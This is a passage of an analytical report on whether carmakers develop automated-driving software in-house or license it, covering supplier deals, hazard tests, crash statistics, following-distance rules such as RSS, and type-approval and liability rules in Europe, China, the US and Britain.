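After Argo and Cruise closed, Ford and GM gave up on running robotaxis themselves but kept developing driving software in-house rather than turning directly to licensing. Ford hired hundreds of Argo's former employees for a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, to work on hands-free driving in cars for private buyers. GM moved Cruise's technical staff to Super Cruise, its own hands-free system. Level 2 systems earn money sooner, since customers pay for them while a human still supervises.

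Volkswagen and Stellantis have moved further towards suppliers. In August 2025, Bosch and Volkswagen's software unit, Cariad, expected to have production-ready software for Level 2 and Level 3 by mid-2026 (Gullapalli, 2025, *Bosch and Cariad advance AI for automated driving*). They were testing it on public roads in Europe, Japan and the United States and planned to enlarge the test fleet. But the alliance ended almost exactly when the software was due, and Volkswagen reportedly turned to Wayve.

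Stellantis announced its own Level 3 system for speeds of up to 60 km/h in February 2025, but had shelved the launch by August. It has since licensed software from Wayve for Level 2. Because Stellantis changed supplier and moved to a lower level of automation together, weak demand for Level 3 could explain much of the decision.

Haomo.AI is a similar case in China. The carmaker Great Wall nurtured the self-driving start-up from 2019, and it was once worth more than $1 billion. It reportedly suspended all operations in November 2025. According to Cao, local media reported at about the same time that Momenta had won a contract for two Great Wall models.

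Argo, Cruise, Haomo and the Cariad alliance all relied on one or two carmakers for most of their money, and couldn't survive a carmaker changing its mind. A supplier with 20 customers can lose one and continue, which gives established suppliers an advantage over these programmes and over new suppliers with few customers.

Some carmakers have also switched from a supplier's system to their own. Tesla used Mobileye's technology until 2016, and NIO used it in its first cars. Both companies wanted to improve the software faster than they thought a supplier would, and both could raise large amounts of money. The closures therefore show that in-house development is hard to sustain unless both management and investors are fully committed to it, but not that every carmaker will eventually license.

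### Which deals have produced cars

A signed agreement is weaker evidence than a car on sale, as the Cariad alliance showed. The table sorts some of the best-known deals by how far they had progressed by early December 2026.

| Carmaker and partner | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz and Momenta | Level 2 city driving in China | On sale |
| Toyota and Momenta | Level 2 city driving in China | On sale |
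| Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia | Level 2 in the new CLA | Launched |
| Volkswagen and XPeng | Level 2 in the ID.UNYX 08 in China | In production since March 2026 |
| Nissan and Wayve | Level 2 in Japan | Due in fiscal 2027 |
| Mercedes-Benz and Wayve | Assisted driving in cities and on highways | Due by about September 2028 |
| Stellantis and Wayve | Hands-free Level 2 in North America | Due in 2028 |
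| Toyota and Waymo | Robotaxis in Japan | Testing from 2027 |
| Toyota and Waymo | Private cars | Under discussion |

Counting such deals as wins for licensing can be misleading. Mercedes-Benz, for example, has three partners for Level 2 driving, but the agreements cover different regions, models and dates, and the one with Nvidia is for joint development. Vimal (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz, Wayve agree production deal for AI driving system*, describes the newest deal as a definitive production agreement, which is a firmer commitment than a trial, but it won't affect sales for some time.

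Mercedes is also an investor in Momenta, as are Toyota, GM and SAIC. DoNews points out that this ties the customers closely to Momenta for now but doesn't stop them from leaving once the technology is mature. The investments also make the contracts slightly weaker evidence of quality, because a carmaker that owns part of a supplier has a reason to help it grow even if a rival's system is just as good.

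Under its agreement with Waymo, Toyota will make the cars, while Waymo keeps the driving system and runs the robotaxi service. Toyota (2026) plans to build electric bZ4X cars for the service at its Takaoka plant, where workers will also install Waymo's sensors and computers. The companies will start testing the cars in Japan in 2027 and plan to take them to Britain and Waymo's other markets in later years.

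Toyota and Waymo say only that they will "continue to explore" automated-driving technology for privately owned cars. They announced a preliminary agreement in April 2025, and 18 months of talks have produced a firm plan for robotaxis but none for private cars. Cost may be one obstacle, because a robotaxi can earn back the price of expensive sensors by carrying passengers for much of the day, while a private car is parked most of the time. If Waymo licenses its system for a Toyota that anyone can buy, it will be the first direct test of whether a Level 4 specialist can win in the private-car market.

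### The Dongchedi hazard tests

Sales and contracts are weak evidence of which systems drive better. The largest public comparison of driving took place in China in July 2025, when the car-information platform Dongchedi tested 36 models with Level 2 systems on staged hazards. Its highway tests used a closed section of real motorway. The hazards included roadworks, a stopped truck at night and a dummy wild boar crossing the road.

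There were six highway hazards, which makes 216 runs if each car faced each hazard once. No car passed all six. The table gives the results for five well-known models, with their systems classified as elsewhere in this discussion.

| Car | Driving system | Highway hazards passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | In-house | 5 of 6 |
| Tesla Model X | In-house | 5 of 6 |
| Denza Z9GT (BYD) | Mainly in-house | 3 of 6 |
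| Aito M9 | Licensed, from Huawei | 3 of 6 |
| Xiaomi SU7 | In-house | 1 of 6 |

The best and worst of these five cars have in-house systems, and the only one with a licensed system is in the middle. If Huawei's jointly branded cars count as in-house, as they do in the association's study, the table has no licensed systems. So Tesla's good result doesn't show that carmakers in general write better driving software than suppliers do.

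Tesla's result was still impressive, because Chinese data rules had limited its use of local recordings for training. It suggests that a system can handle unusual hazards in a country where it has had little training, and weakens the claim that systems need a lot of local data.

The differences between individual cars are less reliable than they look. If two equally good systems each faced six hazards and passed eight of the twelve runs between them, chance alone would produce a split of five to three, or a more uneven one, slightly more than half the time. Tesla's lead over the Aito could therefore be luck. Its lead over the Xiaomi is harder to attribute to chance, because two equally good systems with six passes between them would split five to one or worse only about 8% of the time.

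The conditions also have to be the same for every car. If the vehicle in front swerves half a second later in one run, the car behind has much less time to brake. The Huawei alliance refused to comment on the "so-called" test. A company with a disappointing result has an obvious motive to dismiss the test, but the testers could have answered the objection by repeating each run ten times.

Even a perfectly repeatable version of the test would leave out much of what matters. A system that brakes hard for every shadow might pass all six hazards and still be dangerous in ordinary traffic, because the car behind could hit it. Staged hazards also don't show how often a system gets into trouble on its own, or whether its driver would be paying attention when it does. And the results apply only to the software in the cars that week. A Xiaomi in late 2026 may drive quite differently after more than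 a year of updates.

### Crash rates and private trials

Crash statistics avoid some of these problems because they cover ordinary driving. In its safety report for October 2026, Huawei said that cars using its driver assistance travel 6.02 times as far between serious collisions as the average Chinese driver, according to 新浪汽车. But as with any Level 2 system, the result partly reflects the supervising driver. The cars are also new and mostly expensive, with better brakes than the average vehicle, and their owners may switch the system off when the road looks difficult. So the ratio could be well above one even if the software alone drove worse than a person.

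Waymo's evidence is stronger because its robotaxis have no driver to correct them. In Toyota's announcement, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says its cars are up to 20 times safer than human drivers in the areas where it operates, measured by crashes with serious injuries. "Up to" means this is the most favourable comparison, but it is still good evidence that a specialist can develop a very safe system. It doesn't help much in judging the cheaper Level 2 systems that most carmakers are choosing between.

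Carmakers have better information than the public about how well these systems drive. Volkswagen had its demonstration contest, and the parallel trials that TMTPost describes let Chinese carmakers compare systems in similar cars on the same roads. Their choices are useful evidence because carmakers have a lot to lose from choosing badly. But these choices also depend on price and delivery dates, and carmakers rarely publish their test results.

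A fair public comparison would put a licensed system and an in-house one in the same car model and count crashes over the same kinds of road. Suppose one system has a serious crash every 10 million km and the other has one every 20 million km. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 460 million km with each system. If 100,000 cars had each system, and each car drove 15,000 km a year with the system active for a fifth of that distance, collecting the data would take about 18 months. A large carmaker that uses several suppliers could do this, but it would have to decide how to treat over-the-air updates released during the test.

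## Whether predictable driving requires shared software

How safely a car drives depends partly on whether the people around it can tell what it will do next. A driver following another car towards a green light expects it to keep going, and may be too close to stop if it doesn't. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing because an approaching car has begun to slow down. People form these expectations over years of watching other people drive, and an automated car can violate them while obeying every traffic law.

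*WG*, the page of a working group at the engineering body IEEE, notes that human drivers build up assumptions about other road users from daily experience and that automated cars will also need such assumptions.

One widely licensed system might therefore seem better than 20 in-house ones, because people would have only one driving style to learn. In Digital Trends' *Can't we all just drive along?*, Deborah Hersman, then head of the National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, said that a single system with clear expectations and known ways of failing would be easier to understand. The start-ups nuTonomy and Voyage preferred common rules for how any automated car should behave, for example at a four-way stop. Bryan Salesky, who then ran Argo AI, thought a single system would lock everyone into one design and that a variety of designs would cope better with difficult conditions.

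### How often people run into automated cars from behind

Rear-end crashes are the most useful data on whether automated cars surprise people, because the driver behind has often misjudged what the car in front would do. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that self-driving cars seem to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as cars driven by people. People often repeat that figure, but she gives no source for it and doesn't say which car hit the other.

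Older data looked even worse. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) used the reports that companies testing automated cars in California had to file between 2014 and early 2020. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles. The rate was 3.6 for the cars of more than 3,500 American volunteers in a study whose recording equipment also captured minor bumps.

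Much of that gap came from where the companies tested. In the volunteers' data, the rate in business and industrial areas was 7.6, about twice the average. Cruise, which tested mostly in central San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, while Waymo, which tested mostly in the suburbs around Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4. The difference between Waymo's rate and that of people driving in business areas was small enough that it could be due to chance.

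The newest figures suggest the opposite. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. The three researchers work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. They read each crash report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

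| Rear-end crashes between two vehicles, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| The car hits another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |

The first row is based on only 13 crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower than the human rate to 3% higher. This is weak evidence that people hit Waymo's cars less often than they hit each other, but strong evidence against a rate twice the human one, which would have produced about 43 crashes.

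Confusing a share with a rate could make the problem look worse than it is. Those 13 crashes, which other drivers caused, were 20% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, whereas the same type made up 11% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's share was almost twice as high, even though its rate was lower, because its cars had so few crashes of other kinds.

The two studies' rates don't measure how much Waymo improved, because Goodall counted every contact and Teoh and colleagues left out most of them. Of the 262 front-to-rear crashes reported by all companies with Level 4 cars, Teoh's team judged only 53 serious enough to include. Drivers may therefore still lightly bump automated cars more often than they bump each other. Waymo's cars probably also spent more time on slow streets, where collisions do less damage. Nearly half of their crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25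 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for such a comparison. Its results don't carry over to Level 2 cars, which have a supervising driver.

### Whether unexpected braking is to blame

In phantom braking, a car brakes hard for no visible reason, perhaps because its software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. Cummings reports that by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. The complaints show that the problem exists, but without the distance driven they are little help in estimating how often it happens or how often it leads to a crash.

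A crash in June 2022 shows how a wrong prediction can make a car unpredictable. A Cruise robotaxi began a left turn in front of an oncoming Toyota Prius, then stopped in the middle of the junction because its software predicted that the Prius would turn. The Prius was going too fast to turn and hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both cars. Cummings says the robotaxi's original path was feasible, so it would have done better to carry on.

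But sudden braking doesn't seem to explain most of the older rear-end crashes. Goodall separated crashes in which the automated car was moving from those in which it had stopped.

| Impacts from behind, per million miles | Automated test cars | People driving in business areas |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front moving | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Car in front stopped | 8.9 | 1.8 |

Hard braking should mostly raise the figure in the first row, but the difference there could be due to chance, while the difference in the second row is too large for that. Goodall concluded that where and when the cars stopped was a more plausible cause than the braking itself. Automated cars came to a complete stop at stop signs and before turning right on a red light, and the driver behind may have expected them to roll through.

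*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) found a similar pattern in 322 crashes involving automated cars. The vehicle in front had stopped in 105 of them and was slowing down in 35. A car that had just braked hard to a stop may have been counted as stopped, so braking probably played a part in more than 35 of the crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) addressed the question without using mileage, so it could include companies other than Waymo. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an inflated airbag, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. This difference could mean that automated cars rarely run into other vehicles, or that they brake so abruptly that many drivers run into them.

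Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking and found none, because automated cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This check isn't very convincing, because a car that brakes abruptly is often still moving when the one behind hits it, so a low share of stationary cars is roughly what abrupt braking would produce. The mileage figures from Teoh and colleagues are better evidence. They show that Waymo's ratio is mainly due to its cars rarely hitting others.

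Unexpected behaviour therefore probably caused some of the extra crashes during early testing, more through odd stops than through hard braking. By 2024 Waymo, the largest robotaxi fleet, no longer had a measurable excess of the more serious crashes, even though it operated on streets full of human drivers whose cars did not run its software.

### Software, rules and signals

Cars can share signals even if they share nothing else. Brake lights make cars easier to predict because they are red and mean the same thing on every brand. A lamp showing that a car is driving itself could be standardized in the same way, as could radio messages between vehicles. Danny Shapiro of Nvidia told Digital Trends that such messages would help cars see around corners but would need a common language. The industry was far from agreeing on one, so Nvidia was building systems that could make decisions without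 the messages.

Rules of behaviour can also be shared. The most successful example is driving on the same side of the road, which works for strangers and for software from competing companies. Right-of-way rules work the same way at junctions.

Shared software could make driving more predictable only where the rules leave a choice, such as how long a car waits before turning or how quickly it joins a motorway. Those choices matter to a driver waiting behind it. Writing a rule for every one would be hard, which is the best argument for a single shared system.

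But a single system would change few encounters while most cars still have human drivers. Suppose one car in five drives itself, and cars meet at random. Two automated cars would then meet in 4% of encounters. With four equally common systems, both cars would have the same one in 1% of all encounters, so replacing the four with a single system would change the other 3%. If half of all cars drove themselves, it would change about 19%.

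A single system might also help human drivers, since they would see its habits more often, but only if they could tell which cars were using it. A Nissan and a Mercedes with Wayve's software look different, and a person might be driving either of them at any moment. A car that behaves like an ordinary careful driver would be easier to predict, whatever its software.

Identical software can even create a problem. If two cars with the same cautious system reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends at the same time, both may wait, then both start, then both stop again. A rule that gives one side priority prevents this, and it works just as well if the cars have different systems.

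### A formula for following distance

Mobileye, one of the largest suppliers, has proposed detailed rules of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) named them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules are mathematical versions of ideas that most drivers would accept, such as not running into the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, and slowing down where a parked van could hide a child.

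The simplest rule concerns two cars in one lane. The one behind must leave enough room to stop even if the one in front brakes hard without warning. The minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

where

- d is the distance from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead, with a negative result counting as zero;
- v_r is the speed of the following (rear) car;
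- v_f is the speed of the car in front;
- ρ is the response time, between the front car starting to brake and the following car doing so;
- a is the highest acceleration of the following car during the response time;
- b_r is the lowest rate at which the following car will brake after that;
- b_f is the highest rate at which the front car is assumed to brake.

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating. The third term is the following car's braking distance. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front, which the formula subtracts because that car also moves forward before it stops.

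Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the following car could be accelerating at 2 m/s², and the front car could brake at 8 m/s². If the following car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 80.1 m and the gap to about 39 m.

The table shows how the gap also depends on what the following car assumes about the one ahead.

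| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap if the following car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 20 m |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 39 m |
| No limit (the front car stops dead) | 135 m | 95 m |

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, explains why the two braking rates differ. The front car might make an emergency stop, but the following car should be able to respond with comfortable braking. If the following car were also prepared to brake at 8 m/s², it would need a gap of only 19 m instead of 79 m.

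Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance and follows the rule won't hit the one in front. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car may continue as before for the response time, but must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula makes the minimum gap large enough for the car to do this without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks.

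The proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If it brakes harder, a crash is possible. More generally, *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that other road users also have to meet the method's constraints. A car's following distance also doesn't protect it from being hit by the driver behind.

Very cautious values reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are 5 m long and all keep 79 m apart, a lane carries about 1,290 cars an hour at this speed, compared with about 2,450 at 39 m. On a busy motorway, drivers would also keep moving into a 79 m gap, and the automated car would have to slow down each time to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

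Two systems can drive quite differently even with the same values in the formula. The formula sets only a minimum gap, so one system may stay 80 m behind the car ahead and another 130 m. When the gap becomes too short, one may brake gently at 4 m/s² and the other sharply at 8 m/s², and both comply. The sharper braking would be much more alarming to a driver following behind. The formula therefore helps more with ruling out crashes than with predicting driving style.

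Mobileye would gain if every carmaker licensed its system, but its engineers wrote RSS so that it doesn't depend on how a driving system works. A carmaker could apply the formula to in-house software, or a rival supplier to an end-to-end model. This weakens the claim that predictable driving requires shared software.

### Shared assumptions and a model driver

In April 2022 the IEEE working group published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions behind such formulas. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions developers must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. For instance, when a developer's car is following another, the developer must consider that the car in front may brake. The standard is meant to be technology-neutral, so a company can meet it with RSS or a different model.

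Two companies can follow IEEE 2846 and still choose different values. One could plan for braking at 6 m/s² and another at 8 m/s², which in the example above changes the gap by 19 m. IEEE (2024) describes a companion document, IEEE 3321, with methods for finding suitable values in a given situation and checking them. IEEE 2846 doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and the working group states that it doesn't guarantee safety in every scenario.

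Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 lane-keeping system should avoid any foreseeable crash that a "competent and careful" human driver could avoid. To make this testable, the regulation's guidance describes the driver with numbers. When another vehicle starts to cut in, the model driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the danger and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

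Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and another cuts in ahead of it at a steady 20 m/s. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the model driver brakes, by 5.5 m while the braking builds up and by a further 3.9 m before the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a crash if the gap was at least 21 m when the danger first became noticeable. With a shorter gap, the crash wouldn't count as preventable under the regulation.

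RSS requires a much larger gap in that situation. With the values used earlier, the safe gap is about 110 m if the following car brakes at 4 m/s² and 70 m if it brakes at 6 m/s². The gap is larger because RSS allows for the other car making an emergency stop straight after cutting in, while the calculation with the model driver assumes that it keeps its speed. The model driver is also used to determine which crashes a system has to avoid, whereas RSS is used to determine when a car must start to widen the gap.

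The careful-driver model comes closer to what other people on the road need because it uses a human driver as its reference. But it covers only emergencies, so a system could pass every cut-in test and still irritate or mislead people with hesitant turns. Rules for ordinary driving would need other measures, such as how often a car brakes sharply when nothing is in its way.

### Traffic that mixes driving systems

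Different automated systems have shared roads since the DARPA Urban Challenge of 2007, a driverless-car race that the American defence research agency held on a closed course. Salesky, who helped build the winner, recalled in Digital Trends that the cars interacted in a surprisingly human-like way and that the advanced systems handled other robotic traffic without problems. He also reported no trouble between Argo's cars and competitors' cars in Pittsburgh or the San Francisco area.

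The race went less smoothly than he remembers. The entries from MIT and Cornell University collided at low speed, in one of the first crashes between two full-size driverless cars. Engineers from both teams investigated the crash together and blamed, among other things, difficulty in detecting slow-moving vehicles and a failure to anticipate what the other car would do. Shared software might have helped each car anticipate the other, but it probably wouldn't have made slow-moving vehicles easier to detect.

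In more recent experiments by Raphael Stern and colleagues (2018), one car with a different driving policy smoothed the driving of a whole line of traffic. More than 20 cars drove around a circular track. With people at the wheel, waves of braking appeared even though nothing blocked the road. When the researchers controlled the speed of just one car so that it drove more steadily, the waves faded and the group's fuel consumption fell by as much as 40%.

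The opposite can happen when every car has the same system. George Gunter and colleagues tested adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, in seven models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and calculated what would happen in a line of identical cars. In all seven cases, a small drop in speed at the front would grow as it passed down the line.

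Suppose each car brakes so that its drop in speed is 1.2 times that of the car ahead. After ten such cars, a drop of 2 km/h grows to about 12 km/h. If five of the ten have a smoother system that multiplies the drop by 0.9, the last car slows by only about 3 km/h. If all ten have it, the last car slows by 0.7 km/h.

So a common system could give the best traffic or the worst, depending on the system. A rule that cars mustn't amplify the braking ahead of them would give most of the benefit without requiring every car to use the same system. However, these experiments deal with cars in a single lane, and don't directly compare a city where all automated cars use one system with a city where they use several. Results might differ at junctions, where drivers have to negotiate with each other.

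### Whether a learned model stays predictable

The case for a shared system also depends on the system behaving consistently, which Cummings doubts. She says such a car can drive the same road differently at different times of day, possibly because the angle of the sun affects what its cameras record. A person following the car wouldn't notice any difference in the situation.

Models can also fail when something unusual looks familiar. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cummings, the company attributed the crash to a model that estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus. The model also rejected lidar data that had located the bus correctly. People watching the robotaxi approach would have had little reason to expect it to hit such a large object.

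One remedy is to let a learned model propose a path and have a separate program check it against fixed rules such as RSS. Other road users could then rely on certain limits, even if they couldn't predict the exact path. But the checking program depends on perception software to locate other vehicles. If that software reports an obstacle that doesn't exist, applying a correct rule will make the car brake for it. Such rules therefore can't prevent phantom braking, and neither can sharing the system with more brands.

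Over-the-air updates make predictability harder to maintain. A car that pauses for two seconds before a turn on Monday might pause for half a second on Tuesday. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning code requires repeating all the testing based on miles driven. Retraining an end-to-end model changes far more than one line. If every brand installs an update to a shared system in the same week, other road users have to adjust to all those cars at once, and any fault in the update affects every brand.

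Brands may also tune a licensed system, as Wayve's customers can. If one brand's settings produce a 39 m gap and another's produce a 79 m gap, their cars will behave less alike than cars with unrelated systems that follow the same rule with the same values. The argument that licensing makes cars predictable therefore weakens as carmakers make more use of this freedom.

Carmakers can measure changes in driving style much faster than changes in crash rates. Suppose a system brakes sharply without an obvious cause once every 1,000 km, and an update raises the rate to 1.5 times per 1,000 km. Engineers would need about 78,000 km with each version on similar roads to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. If they first sent the update to 1,000 cars that each drove 3,000 km a year with the system active, they would have enough data in about ten days. They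 could then withdraw the update before most customers received it, whether the software was licensed or their own.

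## How approval, liability and trade rules shape the choice

In Europe and China, a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new type of car, and the approval covers both the vehicle and its driving system. So even if a supplier trains one model for ten brands, each brand must show that its own cars are safe with that model. Other rules determine who pays after a crash and which countries' software a car may contain.

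### One system in two brands' cars

In type approval, an authority assesses a representative car and then lets the carmaker sell others of the same type. The main European rule for Level 2 systems is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The vehicle manufacturer or its representative has to apply for approval, so a supplier such as Wayve can't get its software approved on its own and sell it as a certified part.

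To sell a Fiat 500e with Wayve's Level 2 software in Europe, Stellantis would have to describe the system and its limits, such as the weather in which the cameras become unreliable. It would have to analyse what the car would do after each kind of fault. It would also need a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout a car's life. The approval authority would audit all this and test a Fiat. The tests would include simulating the failure of at least one unit, such as a sensor, to check how the car reacts.

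Mercedes could then reuse some of the evidence. The regulation does not list which evidence carries over, so the table's entries are inferences from the requirements.

| Evidence | Can Mercedes reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Records of how Wayve developed and tested the software | Mostly, if Wayve shares them |
| Simulations | Partly, but Mercedes must show that they match its own car |
| Analysis of faults | For the software, but not for its links to the brakes and steering |
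| Audit of the carmaker's safety management | No |
| Track and road tests | No |
| Tests of driver monitoring and warnings | Only if the cabin equipment is the same |
| Monitoring of cars after sale | No |

Two cars count as the same type only if they share the system's design and any vehicle features that strongly affect how it performs. The Fiat 500e and the Maserati Grecale would probably be separate types, although Stellantis, which makes both, could reuse the audit of its procedures. A carmaker that puts the same in-house system and cameras in similar models has less approval work to repeat.

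Each carmaker vouches for the whole system, including the parts Wayve wrote. Mercedes would have to state that the system's design doesn't make the car unsafe. It would also need a contract or similar arrangement to ensure that Wayve's safety procedures meet the regulation's standards, and it would have to keep the confidential safety analysis available for ten years after production ends. If a supplier shuts down, as Haomo reportedly did, its customers still need those records, so they should get copies before it closes.

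End-to-end models make it harder for a carmaker to vouch for the software. The approval application has to describe how each input affects the system's behaviour. Even the engineers who trained a large neural network can explain this only roughly. In October 2026 Japan proposed that UN experts consider special requirements for such models at Level 3 and above, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce a model's behaviour or find the root cause of a crash. A carmaker that has its own model, or white-box access to a licensed one, can investigate more than a carmaker that receives only finished software.

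If an over-the-air update changes something the authority assessed, the carmaker needs further approval from the authority, which may want new tests. If Wayve finished one update for Fiat and Mercedes, the Fiats might therefore receive it weeks before the Mercedes cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that authorities audit how a company trains, tests and monitors its AI, so that they don't have to re-approve every new version of a model. Suppliers would gain most, because their updates have to go through so many carmakers.

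Repeating the audit for each carmaker that licenses a system is probably not very expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that auditing the software and the company costs $3 million, and testing each vehicle type costs $1 million. A carmaker with an in-house system in 20 types pays $23 million. Ten carmakers that each license a system for two types pay a combined $50 million if they all repeat the full audit. The extra $27 million is small compared with a development bill of $750 million, so delays are likely to matter more than fees.

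In an October 2026 paper, the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) suggested a way to avoid some of the repetition at Level 3 and above. An authority could approve a driving system as a "separate technical unit", as authorities already do with tyres and lights, and then audit the supplier once. But they warn that the requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, that one might withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. They therefore propose that both companies meet the safety management requirements and that testing still take place in actual vehicles.

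### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | Levels | Status in early December 2026 | Whom they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | 2 | In force since 22 September 2024 | In-house developers, slightly |
| UN Regulation 185 | 3 and above | In force on 30 January 2027 at the earliest | Large companies of both kinds |
| China's GB 47955-2026 | 2 | Mandatory from 1 January 2027 | Large companies of both kinds |
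| China's GB 44721-2026 | 3 and 4 | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 | Large companies of both kinds |
| US self-certification and recalls | All | In force, with no approval before sale | Neither |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Cars that can drive themselves | Law since May 2024, but the full scheme isn't running yet | Large suppliers, slightly |

UN Regulation 185 is the first UN regulation to cover automated driving systems in general. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, after which the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Countries that apply it will recognise one another's approvals.

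The forum also adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, under a separate agreement that includes the United States and China. Those countries decide for themselves whether to write it into national law.

Both texts require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that systems do not have to reach any single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. Suppliers and carmakers with long test records and large safety departments will find these requirements easier to meet.

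National law can stop drivers from using a system that has UN approval. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping at up to 130 km/h, but S&P Global reports that only a few countries, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have made the necessary legal changes.

The EU also limits the number of cars that need no driver. *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars* (Popa, 2026) puts the limit at 1,500 vehicles a year, but the European Commission's wording, reproduced by Europalov (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU law, applies it to each vehicle type. A carmaker with one suitable model can therefore register 1,500 cars a year, while a supplier whose system is in ten carmakers' models could be in 15,000. In March 2026 the Commission removed the limit for automated valet parking, according to *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected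 Automated Driving, 2026).

China's Level 2 standard covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, the last of which include urban NOA. It sets rules on what the systems must do, data recording, carmakers' safety guarantees, and user instructions and training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). The standard will affect a large market, since more than 30% of new cars in China now have some form of NOA, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

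Momenta can spread much of the cost of compliance over 26 carmakers, and BYD over millions of its own cars. A carmaker with a small in-house programme can do neither, so the standard will probably lead it to license a system.

The standard for Levels 3 and 4 replaces a voluntary one from 2024, TechNode reports. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft but with more detailed requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A system that meets the UN rules may therefore need extra work before it can be sold in China.

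In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards specifies how well driving software must perform. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after sale, by investigating defects and ordering recalls. Federal safety law treats a defect in original equipment as a defect in the car, so the carmaker has to recall the car even if a supplier wrote the faulty software. If several carmakers use the same equipment, NHTSA's regulations require the supplier and every carmaker to report the defect.

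A carmaker with an in-house system can manage the whole recall itself. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and used an over-the-air update to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. But a supplier can enter the American market without an approval process, so the rules don't clearly favour either side. That is unlikely to change soon, because although NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft global regulation, the comment period runs until July 2027 and the new guidance the agency is preparing is voluntary.

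In Britain, a car needs type approval and then a separate authorisation as self-driving, which the VCA will handle, according to the UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*. The target is for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to the UK government's (2024) notes on the Act. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

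Authorisation makes one company legally responsible for how the car drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" can be the carmaker or the software developer, provided it has the necessary money and competence. Wayve could therefore take on a responsibility that UN Regulation 171 leaves with carmakers. That would appeal to a carmaker without a large software team, although a small supplier might not qualify.

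### Whether common standards favour a shared system

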